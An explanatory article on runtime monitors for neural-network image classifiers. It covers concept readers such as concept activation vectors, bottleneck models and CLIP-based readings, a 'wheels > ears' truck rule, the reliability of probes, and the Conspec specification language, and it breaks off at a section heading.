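# Runtime monitoring of neural networks against concept-level specifications

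## Classifiers, specifications and runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside a neural network while the network is in use. It checks each input, or what the network computes from it, and raises an alarm when a check fails. A concept-level specification is a check written in terms of concepts that a person can name, such as wheels or ears. For example, when an image classifier labels a photograph "truck", a monitor can compare how strongly wheels and ears are present in the network's internal representation of the photograph. Trucks have wheels, and ears normally belong to animals, so the monitor can raise an alarm if wheels are not more strongly present than ears.

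Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, wrote this condition as the formula "if the prediction is truck, then wheels > ears". They say that a network that satisfies it predicts truck for the "right" reasons. Whether the network deserves that description depends on how it uses wheels and ears, not on whether they are present. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, applied 324 comparisons of this kind to each new image.

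### How a classifier arrives at "truck"

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels, each represented by a few numbers for colour, and computes one score per class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Both truck studies use ResNet18, a standard image classifier, adapted to RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, including truck, car, frog and bird.

Such a network has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, is a long stack of layers that turns the pixels into a list of 512 numbers, called the embedding of the image. The head turns the embedding into scores. In this ResNet18 the head is a single linear layer. For each class, it multiplies the 512 numbers by 512 learned weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. If w is the embedding, the ten scores are Aw + b, where A is a 10 × 512 table of weights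 and b holds the ten constants. The head has no access to the pixels, so any information about wheels that affects the label has to pass through the embedding, which makes it a natural place to look for concepts.

None of the 512 numbers comes with the name "wheels", though. To get at concepts one needs a way to compare whole embeddings, and the usual one is cosine similarity. It treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way:

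cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. The result ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in either list doesn't change the result, because it depends only on direction.

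A vision-language model has an image encoder and a text encoder that map pictures and text into one embedding space, where cosine similarity can compare them. Training on captioned images adjusts both encoders until each image lands close to its own caption. The truck studies use OpenAI's CLIP, which can classify a photograph with no training on the classes in question. One writes a caption for each class, such as "An image of a truck", and picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to that of the photograph. Mangal and colleagues measured 98.79% accuracy for this procedure on RIVAL10, against 96.73% for the ResNet18 whose head was trained on that dataset.

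Captions can also describe concepts, such as "a photo containing a metallic object" or a caption about wheels. An image's similarity to such a caption is read as the strength of that concept. The statement wheels > ears then means that the image is more similar to the wheels caption than to the ears caption. Using ResNet18's embedding instead of CLIP's also requires a fitted map from one space to the other.

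### Why nobody writes "pedestrian" in pixels

For ordinary software, a formal specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). A common form pairs a precondition on the input with a postcondition on the output. For a sorting routine, the precondition could be that the input is a list of numbers, and the postcondition that the output contains the same numbers in ascending order. This specification is complete because it allows exactly one output for each legal input. Without the requirement that the numbers be the same, it would be partial. It would permit some wrong outputs, but a routine that returns 5 before 3 would still violate it.

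Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to specify a function that takes an array of pixels and returns whether the image contains a pedestrian. A complete specification would have to pick out every arrangement of colours that shows a pedestrian, in any coat and any weather, and no other arrangement. Descriptions in words work a little better. Anything standing with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is very probably a pedestrian, but this description leaves out a person in a wheelchair. "Less than 8 feet tall" is true of practically all pedestrians, but also of many other things.

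Describing a "pedestrian" by body parts also runs into the grounding problem, because nobody can define "leg", "torso" or "head" in pixels either. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

One way engineers work around this is to specify error rates. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system, requires the pedestrian recogniser to reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres and to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. These targets describe performance over many images, so they cannot show whether the output for the current frame is correct.

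Another approach is to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle and leave the network out. Seshia and colleagues favour this because it is fairly easy to state that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out that checking such a requirement with simple sensors has limits. A factory robot can compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser detects. But a car on the road should stop for a pedestrian and perhaps only slow down for a moving vehicle, and the laser signal does not distinguish the two. They conclude that the requirement has to refer to the network's input, activations or output.

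The truck rule is a weak partial specification of this sort. It rules out the label "truck" when ears are at least as strong as wheels, but it does not determine the right label for any image. The grounding problem also remains, since "wheels" is as undefinable in pixels as "truck", though its meaning now comes from a second learned model, CLIP. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs hold only relative to how CLIP represents each concept.

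### Testing, verification and monitoring

In static testing, a tester runs the network on a chosen set of labelled images before deployment and counts the mistakes. On the roughly 5,000 test images of RIVAL10, an accuracy of 96.73% means about 160 wrong labels. A tester can also measure how often a concept statement holds, such as the share of truck photographs that satisfy wheels > ears. Both results are frequencies on the test images, and they carry over to later images to the extent that those images resemble the test set.

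Static verification also takes place before deployment, but aims at a proof. Seshia and colleagues describe a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. For the truck rule, the verifier searches a defined region of embeddings for a point that the head labels "truck" even though the concept "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels". If there is no such point, the rule holds throughout the region, including at embeddings that no test image has produced.

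A runtime monitor checks each input as it arrives while the network is in use, and its verdict applies only to that input. Salay and Czarnecki list this among the uses of a partial specification, where a violation indicates a fault and can trigger an intervention, such as switching the function off and bringing the vehicle to a safe state. In ordinary software, a monitor can often check directly whether a property holds, but in perception it cannot, because camera frames arrive without correct labels. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list the indirect methods that remain. A monitor can compare the output with another sensor, with domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, or with earlier frames, or it can examine how the network reached its decision. The truck rule is an attempt at the last of these.

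Because the evidence is indirect, a monitor can miss errors or raise false alarms, and these two kinds of mistake need separate measures. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of the network's wrong outputs on which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of correctly handled inputs on which it raises one. Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor that always raises an alarm has a detection rate of 100%. A third measure, precision, is the share of alarms that fall on actual errors.

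### Where a monitor can look

In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) sort monitors by whether they observe the network's input, internal representation or output. Their survey covers only monitors that sit outside the network and leave it unmodified, so developers do not have to retrain the network and it keeps any certification it has.

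An input monitor checks the image itself. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images like those in the training set. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. Simpler signal-processing checks can detect water droplets on the lens or unusual lighting, but according to Ferreira and colleagues they miss subtler changes such as a new class of object. Input monitors are easy to build separately because they don't depend on the classifier, but this also makes it hard to use them to predict where the classifier will fail, since two networks trained on the same data can behave differently on the same new image.

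Monitors of the internal representation read the values that a network's layers compute before it outputs a label. Henzinger and colleagues proposed a simple version in 2019. It records the range of values that each neuron in a hidden layer takes during training and raises an alarm when a new input produces a value outside that range. These layers contain a good deal of information, but reading it can take considerable computation. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer to monitor or which method to use, because the best combination varies by dataset.

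An output monitor uses only what the network returns. The simplest kind checks the network's confidence. Classifiers commonly convert their scores into probabilities, which are positive numbers that add up to 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these is low. However, a network can be confident about an input that belongs to none of its classes. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits, and for around 4,000 of them the classifier returned some digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Other output monitors check a sequence of outputs for consistency, since a real object should not repeatedly disappear and reappear between video frames.

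The truck rule combines two of these positions, taking the label from the output and the strengths of wheels and ears from the embedding. Running CLIP directly on the photograph instead would make the concept half of the check an input monitor. That would show whether the photograph contains wheels, but not whether ResNet18's embedding contains any information about them.

### Monitors without a specification

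Many monitors compare a new input with the training data and raise an alarm if it looks unfamiliar. They have no rule about trucks or anything else. Schotschneider and colleagues compiled a table of sixteen methods, eight of which are listed as detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The earliest entry is a method from *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018).

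Their monitor watches a layer close to the output whose neurons use the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron counts as on (1) if its value is above zero and off (0) otherwise, so each image produces a string of ones and zeros called its activation pattern. After training, the developer feeds the training images through the network again. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all images that the network classified correctly.

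The monitor also accepts patterns close to a stored one, because requiring an exact match would be too strict. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions at which they differ. With a tolerance γ, the "comfort zone" of a class consists of the stored patterns and every pattern within Hamming distance γ of one of them. If the only stored pattern is 001 and γ is 1, the zone contains 001, 101, 011 and 000. When the network later assigns an input to a class, the monitor warns if the input's pattern is outside that class's zone. In the paper's illustration, the network classifies a scooter as a car, and the monitor warns because no car in the training data produced a similar pattern.

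The monitor stores the set of bit strings compactly in a binary decision diagram, so the lookup is fast, taking time at most proportional to the number of monitored neurons. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for wide layers the developer monitors only the neurons that most influence the class score.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. They reported how often the monitor raised an alarm and what share of the alarms were for misclassified images. The detection and false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from those figures.

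| Tolerance γ | Images with an alarm | Alarms that are errors | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% | about 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | about 37% | about 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | about 16% | about 0.4% |

The network makes 119 errors per 10,000 digits. With no tolerance (γ = 0), the monitor raises 766 alarms and catches about 82 of these errors; with γ = 2, it raises 60 alarms and catches about 19. The paper emphasises how few alarms the second setting raises, but that setting misses five errors in six. For German traffic signs, the paper builds a monitor for the stop sign only. Raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced alarms from 32.92% of images to 4.58% and increased the share of alarms that corresponded to network errors from 10.13% to 54.54%.

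This monitor raises an alarm only when no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced the observed pattern or one within the tolerance. Cheng and colleagues see this certainty as an advantage for safety certification. However, the network can still be right when the pattern is unfamiliar. Even at γ = 2, about two thirds of the alarms on MNIST were for digits the network had classified correctly. Ferreira and colleagues note more generally that unusual inputs can be safe and familiar-looking ones dangerous, and they recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch.

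The alarm also doesn't identify what is unfamiliar. Cheng and colleagues chose layers near the output because neurons there tend to respond to high-level features, so wheels or ears may well contribute to a strange pattern, but the monitor doesn't label them. If the truck photograph triggers the alarm, an engineer learns only that its pattern differs in some bits from every stored truck pattern, and would have to investigate further to find out whether ears were involved. If enough training photographs of trucks produced a similar pattern, the monitor raises no alarm, even if ears contributed to the pattern.

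## How a concept is read from a network, and when the reading is wrong

To check a rule such as wheels > ears, a monitor needs a concept reader. This is a function that takes an input, or a network's internal values for it, and returns how strongly a concept is present. Mangal and colleagues call it a concept representation map and accept any function that returns one number per concept, even another neural network. The four common designs differ in the labels they need and in whether the developer has to change the classifier.

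### A direction learned from example images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector. To get one for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the trained network and records the values at one layer, so that each photograph becomes a list of numbers z. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. It looks for weights v and a constant b such that

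v · z + b > 0

for the striped photographs and v · z + b < 0 for the others. The weights v are the concept activation vector. Geometrically, v is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the striped side. For a new image, the reading is v · z + b, or the cosine between v and z, and a higher value means "more striped".

Each example image needs only a yes-or-no label for the concept. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with 30 images from a search engine. The network needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes.

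The procedure always produces a vector, even from a set of images with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random photographs. For each vector they measure how often a small step in its direction raises the score of the class under study, and they discard the concept if that share doesn't differ reliably from one half. This removes meaningless vectors, but a vector that reliably tracks the wrong feature can still pass. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties a CEO may wear.

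They also describe a relative version that suits strength comparisons. The analyst trains the linear classifier to tell photographs of wheels from photographs of ears, without using random images. The resulting direction separates images that are more like wheels from images that are more like ears.

### A small model that marks where the concept is

A concept activation vector gives one number for the whole image, but a rule such as "heads and limbs belong to a person" requires the monitor to locate the limbs. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) attach a pixel-wise concept model to one layer of a trained object detector.

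In a convolutional network, a layer outputs a stack of channels, each of which holds one value for every position on a coarse grid laid over the image. The concept model applies a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies each channel's value at a position by a learned weight and adds up the results, using the same weights at every position. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then turns the sum s into a number between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes about 0.95. The result is a coarse mask that shows how strongly "arm" is present at each position, and the monitor can enlarge it to the size of the image. In effect, this is Kim and colleagues' linear classifier applied separately at every position.

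Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, traces the design to an earlier method, Net2Vec. A few labelled samples are enough to train it, but the labels take more work than a yes or no per image because they must mark which pixels show the concept. For the detectors, Schwalbe and colleagues derived these pixel masks from MS COCO, a large photograph collection in which annotators had marked the positions of eyes, wrists, ankles and other body points.

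The resulting masks are rough. A common measure of their accuracy is intersection over union, the area the predicted and true masks share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. With the better of the two detectors and a tuned threshold, the masks scored 0.44 for eyes and 0.18 for wrists. Schwalbe and colleagues say that masks may be wrong because training fails to converge, the concept samples are biased, or the network doesn't represent the concept well enough.

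Their rules also use the mask values as degrees of truth, so calibration is important. Of all the pixels with a value of 0.8 for "arm", about 80% should show an arm. In their experiments, a standard loss produced better-calibrated values than losses that give concept pixels extra weight because they are rare, which left the values badly calibrated.

### A classifier built around its concepts

Both of these readers work on an already trained network, and they fail if the network never learned the concept in a form that a linear model can detect. A concept bottleneck model avoids this by making the concepts part of the classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) splits the classifier into a part g, which turns the image into a list of named concept values, and a part f, which predicts the label from those values alone. A developer can convert an ordinary network by resizing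 one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept.

This requires concept labels for the training images in addition to the class labels. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
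- Sequential: g learns in the same way, but f learns from g's predictions.
- Joint: both parts learn together, and the training minimises the label error plus a constant λ times the concept error.

On the x-rays, the bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network or slightly better. The bird results show more of a trade-off.

| Model (birds) | Wrong species | Wrong concept values |
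|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, concepts read by a linear classifier | 17.5% | 9.3% |

In the last row, a linear classifier added after training reads the concepts from an ordinary network's neurons. This network identified the species best, but the classifier made about three times as many concept errors as the bottleneck models did.

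Even with low concept error, g may not be using the right part of the bird. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow black-winged. A network that recognised crows by their beaks would therefore get "black wings" right without using the wings. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model can learn spurious correlations and still achieve high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied interpretability methods to trained bottleneck models and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input.

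A related problem is leakage, where the concept values carry information about the label beyond what the concept's name covers. Concept values are usually decimals, which can hold this extra information. Suppose a model learns to give "black wings" a value of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both values mean yes, but f can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats leakage as an established weakness of the original method and cites three studies of it.

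Joint training allows the most leakage, because the label error helps shape the concept values. Koh and colleagues note that the joint model can modify its concepts to improve the species prediction, and it closes most of the gap to the ordinary network. Their figures don't show how much of that improvement comes from leakage. In independent training, f learns only from true yes-or-no values, so it cannot learn a hidden code. Leakage is a danger for a monitor because a rule about black wings can hold on both birds while the decision depends on the difference between 0.91 and 0.97.

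### A direction learned from captions

The text-based reader needs no concept labels. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues introduced it in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), and Mangal and colleagues adopted it for the truck rule.

Mangal and colleagues first put the concept's name into about seventy caption templates, including "a blurry photo of a …" and "a photo containing a … object". CLIP's text encoder turns each caption into an embedding, and the average of these embeddings is the concept vector q. Averaging reduces the influence of any one wording.

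The next step is to connect the classifier with CLIP. Each training image goes through both networks, which gives a classifier embedding w and a CLIP embedding z of the same picture. A least-squares fit then finds the table of weights M and the list of constants d that minimise the average of

‖Mw + d − z‖²

over the training images. A map of the form Mw + d is called affine. Moayeri and colleagues restricted themselves to affine maps because a more flexible one could change the meaning of the embedding on the way. The fit needs only the pictures, without any labels. After that, a new concept costs no more than a new set of captions.

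For a new image, the strength of the concept is cos(Mw + d, q). If the network under study is CLIP, the map is unnecessary and the strength is cos(z, q).

A strength comparison between two concepts simplifies further. Both cosines have the length of Mw + d in the denominator, so it cancels, and wheels > ears holds exactly when

(Mw + d) · (q_wheels/‖q_wheels‖ − q_ears/‖q_ears‖) > 0.

The left side is a weighted sum of the numbers in w plus a constant, so the comparison is a linear classifier on the embedding. It has the same form as Kim and colleagues' relative vector for wheels against ears, but its direction comes from captions instead of photographs.

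Comparing concepts also avoids the need to choose a threshold for the raw cosine similarities. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate cones. The embedding of a picture of wheels therefore doesn't coincide with that of the caption "wheels", and there is no obvious cosine above which wheels count as present. However, if the captions for a concept lie unusually far from all photographs, that concept will lose comparisons even on images where it is plainly visible.

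| Reader | Labels for the concept | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vector | Yes or no for each example image | Unchanged | One number per image |
| Pixel-wise concept model | Mask for each example image | Unchanged | One number per position |
| Concept bottleneck model | Concept values for the training images | Retrained around the concepts | One number per image, passed on to the label |
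| Text-based reader | None, only captions | Unchanged | One number per image |

### How well the caption-based reading works

RIVAL10 is useful for testing this reader because annotators marked each image for 18 attributes, including wheels, ears, metallic and text. Moayeri and colleagues compared the readings with these labels and obtained an area under the ROC curve of 0.8. Given one image with an attribute and one without it, the reading is therefore higher for the image with the attribute about 80% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then trained a linear layer to predict the class from the readings alone, and this bottleneck model reached 93.8% accuracy.

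Mangal and colleagues trained their map from ResNet18 to a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder on the 21,000 RIVAL10 training images. On the test images, the map had a coefficient of determination (R²) of 0.786, which means it predicts about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings from ResNet18's embeddings and misses the other 21%.

They then checked whether the readings agree with what people expect of each class. They counted a concept as relevant to a class if annotators had marked it on more than 70% of that class's training images. For trucks, the relevant concepts were wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. Each of these six should be stronger than each of the other twelve concepts, which gives 72 comparisons. For each comparison, they calculated a satisfaction probability, the share of the class's test images on which the comparison holds. Perfect readings would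 give a probability close to 1 for every comparison.

With CLIP's own image embeddings, Mangal and colleagues report consistently high probabilities for trucks except in comparisons involving "text", and similar results for cars and the other classes. The mapped ResNet18 embeddings showed the same trends. They don't explain the exception for "text", even though most of the truck photographs contain lettering. The captions may be partly responsible, since the templates produce phrases such as "a photo containing a text object", which few people would write under a picture. Mangal and colleagues leave any concept that CLIP represents poorly out of the verification.

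These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the satisfaction probabilities are averages over a class. A reader that only recognised trucks, and returned the same typical concept strengths for each one, would pass all 72 comparisons. Moayeri and colleagues' test is stricter because it uses labels for individual images, but wheels and vehicles appear together so consistently in RIVAL10 that recognising the class would also help a lot there.

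The fitted map can also make a rule hold when the network's embedding has no information about the concepts the rule compares. Suppose ResNet18's embedding contained only the class of the image and nothing about wheels. The best least-squares map would then send every truck to the average CLIP embedding of trucks. That average is presumably closer to "wheels" than to "ears", so the mapped reader would return wheels > ears for every image the encoder places among the trucks. An R² of 0.786 doesn't rule out a milder version of this problem, because some of the variation the map predicts is the difference between the ten classes.

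### Accurate readings of the wrong thing

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) examined how well a probe, a linear classifier trained to detect a concept, can perform by using things that merely accompany that concept. They used concept activation vectors on ResNet50, a larger version of ResNet18, for 148 object concepts from Broden, a dataset with masks for each object. They trained each probe on 50 images with its concept and 50 without it.

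They then built a deliberately wrong probe. For "horse", for example, they ran the ordinary horse probe on further images without horses until it had wrongly marked 50 of them as containing one. They trained a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from other images without horses. They then tested this second probe on finding horses, although none of its training images contained one.

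Averaged over all concepts, the deliberately wrong probes were right 74% of the time and the ordinary ones 81%, while guessing gives 50%. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are different objects from the same kind of room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

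The similarity of 0.62 calls for some caution, because the ordinary probe selected the second probe's training images, which made some resemblance inevitable. Some of the false positives may also share real features with the concept, as cows and horses both have legs. The accuracy of 74% is still a serious warning, because it shows that a probe can score nearly as well as usual without training on any examples of its concept.

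In their other experiment, which doesn't depend on this selection, they kept the object in each test image and replaced the background with a random image that did not contain the concept. The table also includes probes they trained on masks, a method that rewards a probe for responding where the object is.

| Probe | Ordinary images | Replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on yes-or-no labels | 82.9% | 55.1% |
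| The same, with equal weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Trained on masks | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| The same, with equal weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The usual kind of probe performs almost no better than guessing. Part of the drop may come from ResNet50 itself, which was never trained on pasted scenes. But that can't explain all of it, because the mask-trained probes were given the same scenes and lost much less. The method in the last row, which is close in design to the pixel-wise concept model, has the best result on replaced backgrounds, though 60.7% is hardly reliable.

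In visualisations, the "car" probe appeared to respond to roads and vegetation as well as cars. The "building" probe often appeared to rely on the upper corners of the image, which, according to the paper, may have served as a check for sky. With only 100 training images and embeddings with far more than 100 dimensions, the probes separated every training set perfectly. Many directions can do that, and training does not particularly favour the one a person had in mind. More training images helped the ordinary probes.

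An error in reading a concept can keep a monitor from catching a misclassification. Suppose a classifier labels a deer on a road "truck", and the monitor checks that wheels > ears holds for trucks. If the "wheels" reading responds to road, it rises on this image, so the condition may well hold, in which case the monitor raises no alarm.

### CLIP's own associations

Captions don't remove this problem. CLIP's training rewards any feature that helps match a picture to its caption. If pictures whose captions mention wheels usually show roads, then road features also help with the match, and the training objective doesn't force CLIP to separate roads from wheels. An engineer who specifies a concept with the word "wheels" may therefore get one that also includes roads.

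The weak results for "text" are one sign that CLIP's readings are uneven. Moayeri and colleagues found another: in a few cases, much smaller networks mapped into CLIP's space classified images more accurately than CLIP did, particularly when the task was to recognise colours. But neither finding measures spurious associations. The tests on RIVAL10 can't measure them either, because images with wheels in that dataset nearly always include the usual surroundings of wheels too.

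A better test would adapt the background replacement used in *Probing the Probes*. RIVAL10 includes masks for its attributes, so a tester could cut the wheels out of a truck photograph, or paste them into a different scene, and check whether the "wheels" reading changes accordingly. Until someone tests a rule's concepts this way, "wheels" is best understood as a label for a CLIP direction correlated with the presence of wheels.

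### Reading from the classifier or from the image

The text-based reader comes in two versions. The mapped reader passes ResNet18's embedding through the fitted map. The direct reader runs CLIP's image encoder on the photograph and does not use ResNet18. The two would always agree if the map were perfect, but Mangal and colleagues show two images on which they disagree.

| True class | ResNet18's label | CLIP's label from the photograph | CLIP's label from the mapped embedding |
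|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | Ship | Plane | Ship |
| Ship | Frog | Ship | Frog |

In both cases, the mapped embedding repeats ResNet18's mistake, because ResNet18's encoder placed the plane among the ships and the map carried the error into CLIP's space. A monitor that used the mapped reader would probably find ship concepts and accept the label "ship", while one that used the direct reader would probably find wings and raise an alarm. Mangal and colleagues present the images as evidence that the two spaces are not perfectly aligned. For runtime monitoring, the images matter mainly because they show the mapped reader and the classifier failing together.

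The mapped reader can still catch errors that arise after the encoder. If the embedding contains clear evidence of ears but the head returns "truck", the reading will contradict the label. But ResNet18's head is only one linear layer, so most of the processing that could go wrong happens in the encoder, which this reader cannot check independently.

The direct reader provides that independent view, but it can't explain the classifier's decision. For example, it may detect wheels in a photograph that ResNet18 labelled "truck" because of the road. The monitor must also run a second large network on every input. On RIVAL10, CLIP was the more accurate classifier, so an engineer could compare the two labels without using concepts. The concept rule is then worth adding only if it catches errors that this comparison misses or makes the alarm easier to understand.

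Even a correct reading from the classifier's own embedding doesn't show whether the classifier used the concept. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, point out that a linear probe shows only that a network encodes a concept. Finding out whether the concept affects the decision takes a further test, such as the one Kim and colleagues built on their vectors. Dreyer and colleagues add that both methods look only for concepts that somebody has thought to name. A reading won't reveal "road", for example, if nobody includes it in the list.

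### How shared failures hide errors

The effect of shared failure is easy to underestimate from a reader's overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier errs on 3 inputs in 100 and a reader fails on 10 in 100. Suppose also that the monitor catches a classifier error when, and only when, the reading is right, and that a wrong reading on a correctly classified input causes a false alarm.

If the classifier and the reader fail independently, the reader is wrong on 10% of the classifier's errors, so 0.3 errors in every 100 inputs go undetected. If the same conditions cause both to fail, and the reader is wrong on 70% of the classifier's errors, then 2.1 in every 100 go undetected, seven times as many.

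| Per 100 inputs | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors | 3 | 3 |
| Reader failures | 10 | 10 |
| Errors without an alarm | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with an alarm | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| False alarms | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 30% |
| Precision | about 22% | about 10% |

The reader is 90% accurate in both columns, so an ordinary validation would not distinguish them. The relevant measure is its accuracy on the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but there are few of these. ResNet18 misclassifies about 160 of the RIVAL10 test images, or about 3%. Suppose these errors were spread evenly over the classes. If the mapped reader gave the expected reading on every correctly classified truck and a wrong one on every misclassified truck, the satisfaction probability for trucks would still be about 97%.

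Satisfaction probabilities also group images by their true class, but a monitor at runtime has only the predicted class. To estimate how a rule will perform in use, a tester would have to collect the misclassified images, check each one against the rule for its predicted class, and count the violations. With 160 errors across ten classes, there would be about 16 images per class, too few for a precise estimate of any single rule.

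## Writing a specification in concepts

After choosing a concept reader, an engineer has to write down the properties that should hold, precisely enough for a program to check them. Mangal and colleagues designed a small logical language called Conspec for this purpose.

### The Conspec language

Conspec has two basic statements about an input x:

- The strength predicate >(x, con1, con2), usually shortened to con1 > con2, means that con1 is more strongly present in x than con2.
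- The statement predict(x, c) means that the classifier assigns x to class c.

Longer statements combine these with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or). The complete grammar fits on one line, where E stands for any legal expression and the upright bars separate the options:

E ::= >(x, con1, con2) | predict(x, c) | ¬E | E ∧ E | E ∨ E

An implication A ⇒ B, "if A then B", is shorthand for ¬A ∨ B. The truck rule becomes predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

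Whether an expression is true depends on a classifier f, an input v and a concept reader rep. The strength predicate is true when rep(con1)(v) is greater than rep(con2)(v). The statement predict(x, c) is true when c alone has the highest score, so a tie for the highest score makes it false for every class. The connectives have their usual meanings.

Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "truck" and the reader returns 0.24 for wheels and 0.19 for ears. The truck rule holds, but it would fail if the two readings were swapped. If the label is "frog", the rule holds whatever the readings are, because its "if" part is false. A network that never predicts truck therefore satisfies the truck rule on every image. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, warn that rules whose conditions never apply can inflate the share of satisfied rules, and so they don't use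 that share as their main measure.

A specification also needs an input scope B, the set of inputs for which it should hold. Mangal and colleagues write

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e

when the expression e is true for every input in B. The scope can be all possible inputs, a region of them or a set of test images. A runtime monitor in effect checks the rule on a scope that contains only the image that has just arrived.

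Because rep is part of the definition, a rule has no truth value until someone chooses a reader. When the mapped and direct versions of the text-based reader disagree, the truck rule can be true under one and false under the other for the same photograph and label. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, a position paper that preceded the 2026 study, object that CLIP is imprecise about terms that differ little visually, such as "circle" and "octagon". A correct rule about octagonal signs could therefore fail on an ordinary stop sign.

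### When an image "has" a concept

People tend to say that a picture has wheels, not that its wheels are stronger than its ears. Conspec builds this kind of statement out of comparisons. The expression hasCon(x, con) is true when con is stronger than every other concept on the list:

hasCon(x, con) := (con > con1) ∧ (con > con2) ∧ … for all other concepts.

Taken literally, this allows an image to have only one concept. Mangal and colleagues give this example of a rule:

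hasCon(metallic) ∧ hasCon(wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(ears) ⇒ predict(truck) ∨ predict(car)

The rule's first two conditions require metallic > wheels and wheels > metallic, which cannot both be true, so the rule would never apply. In practice, Mangal and colleagues compare a concept only with those irrelevant to x. However, which concepts are irrelevant depends on what the image shows, information a monitor doesn't have. Whoever writes a rule can avoid this problem by fixing the comparison list in advance. For a rule about trucks and cars, the list could contain the concepts irrelevant to both, such as wings, ears and beak.

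The negation is also weaker than it looks. ¬hasCon(ears) is true if any concept on the comparison list is at least as strong as ears, so a photograph can count as not having ears even when ears are the second strongest of eighteen concepts.

### The two directions of implication

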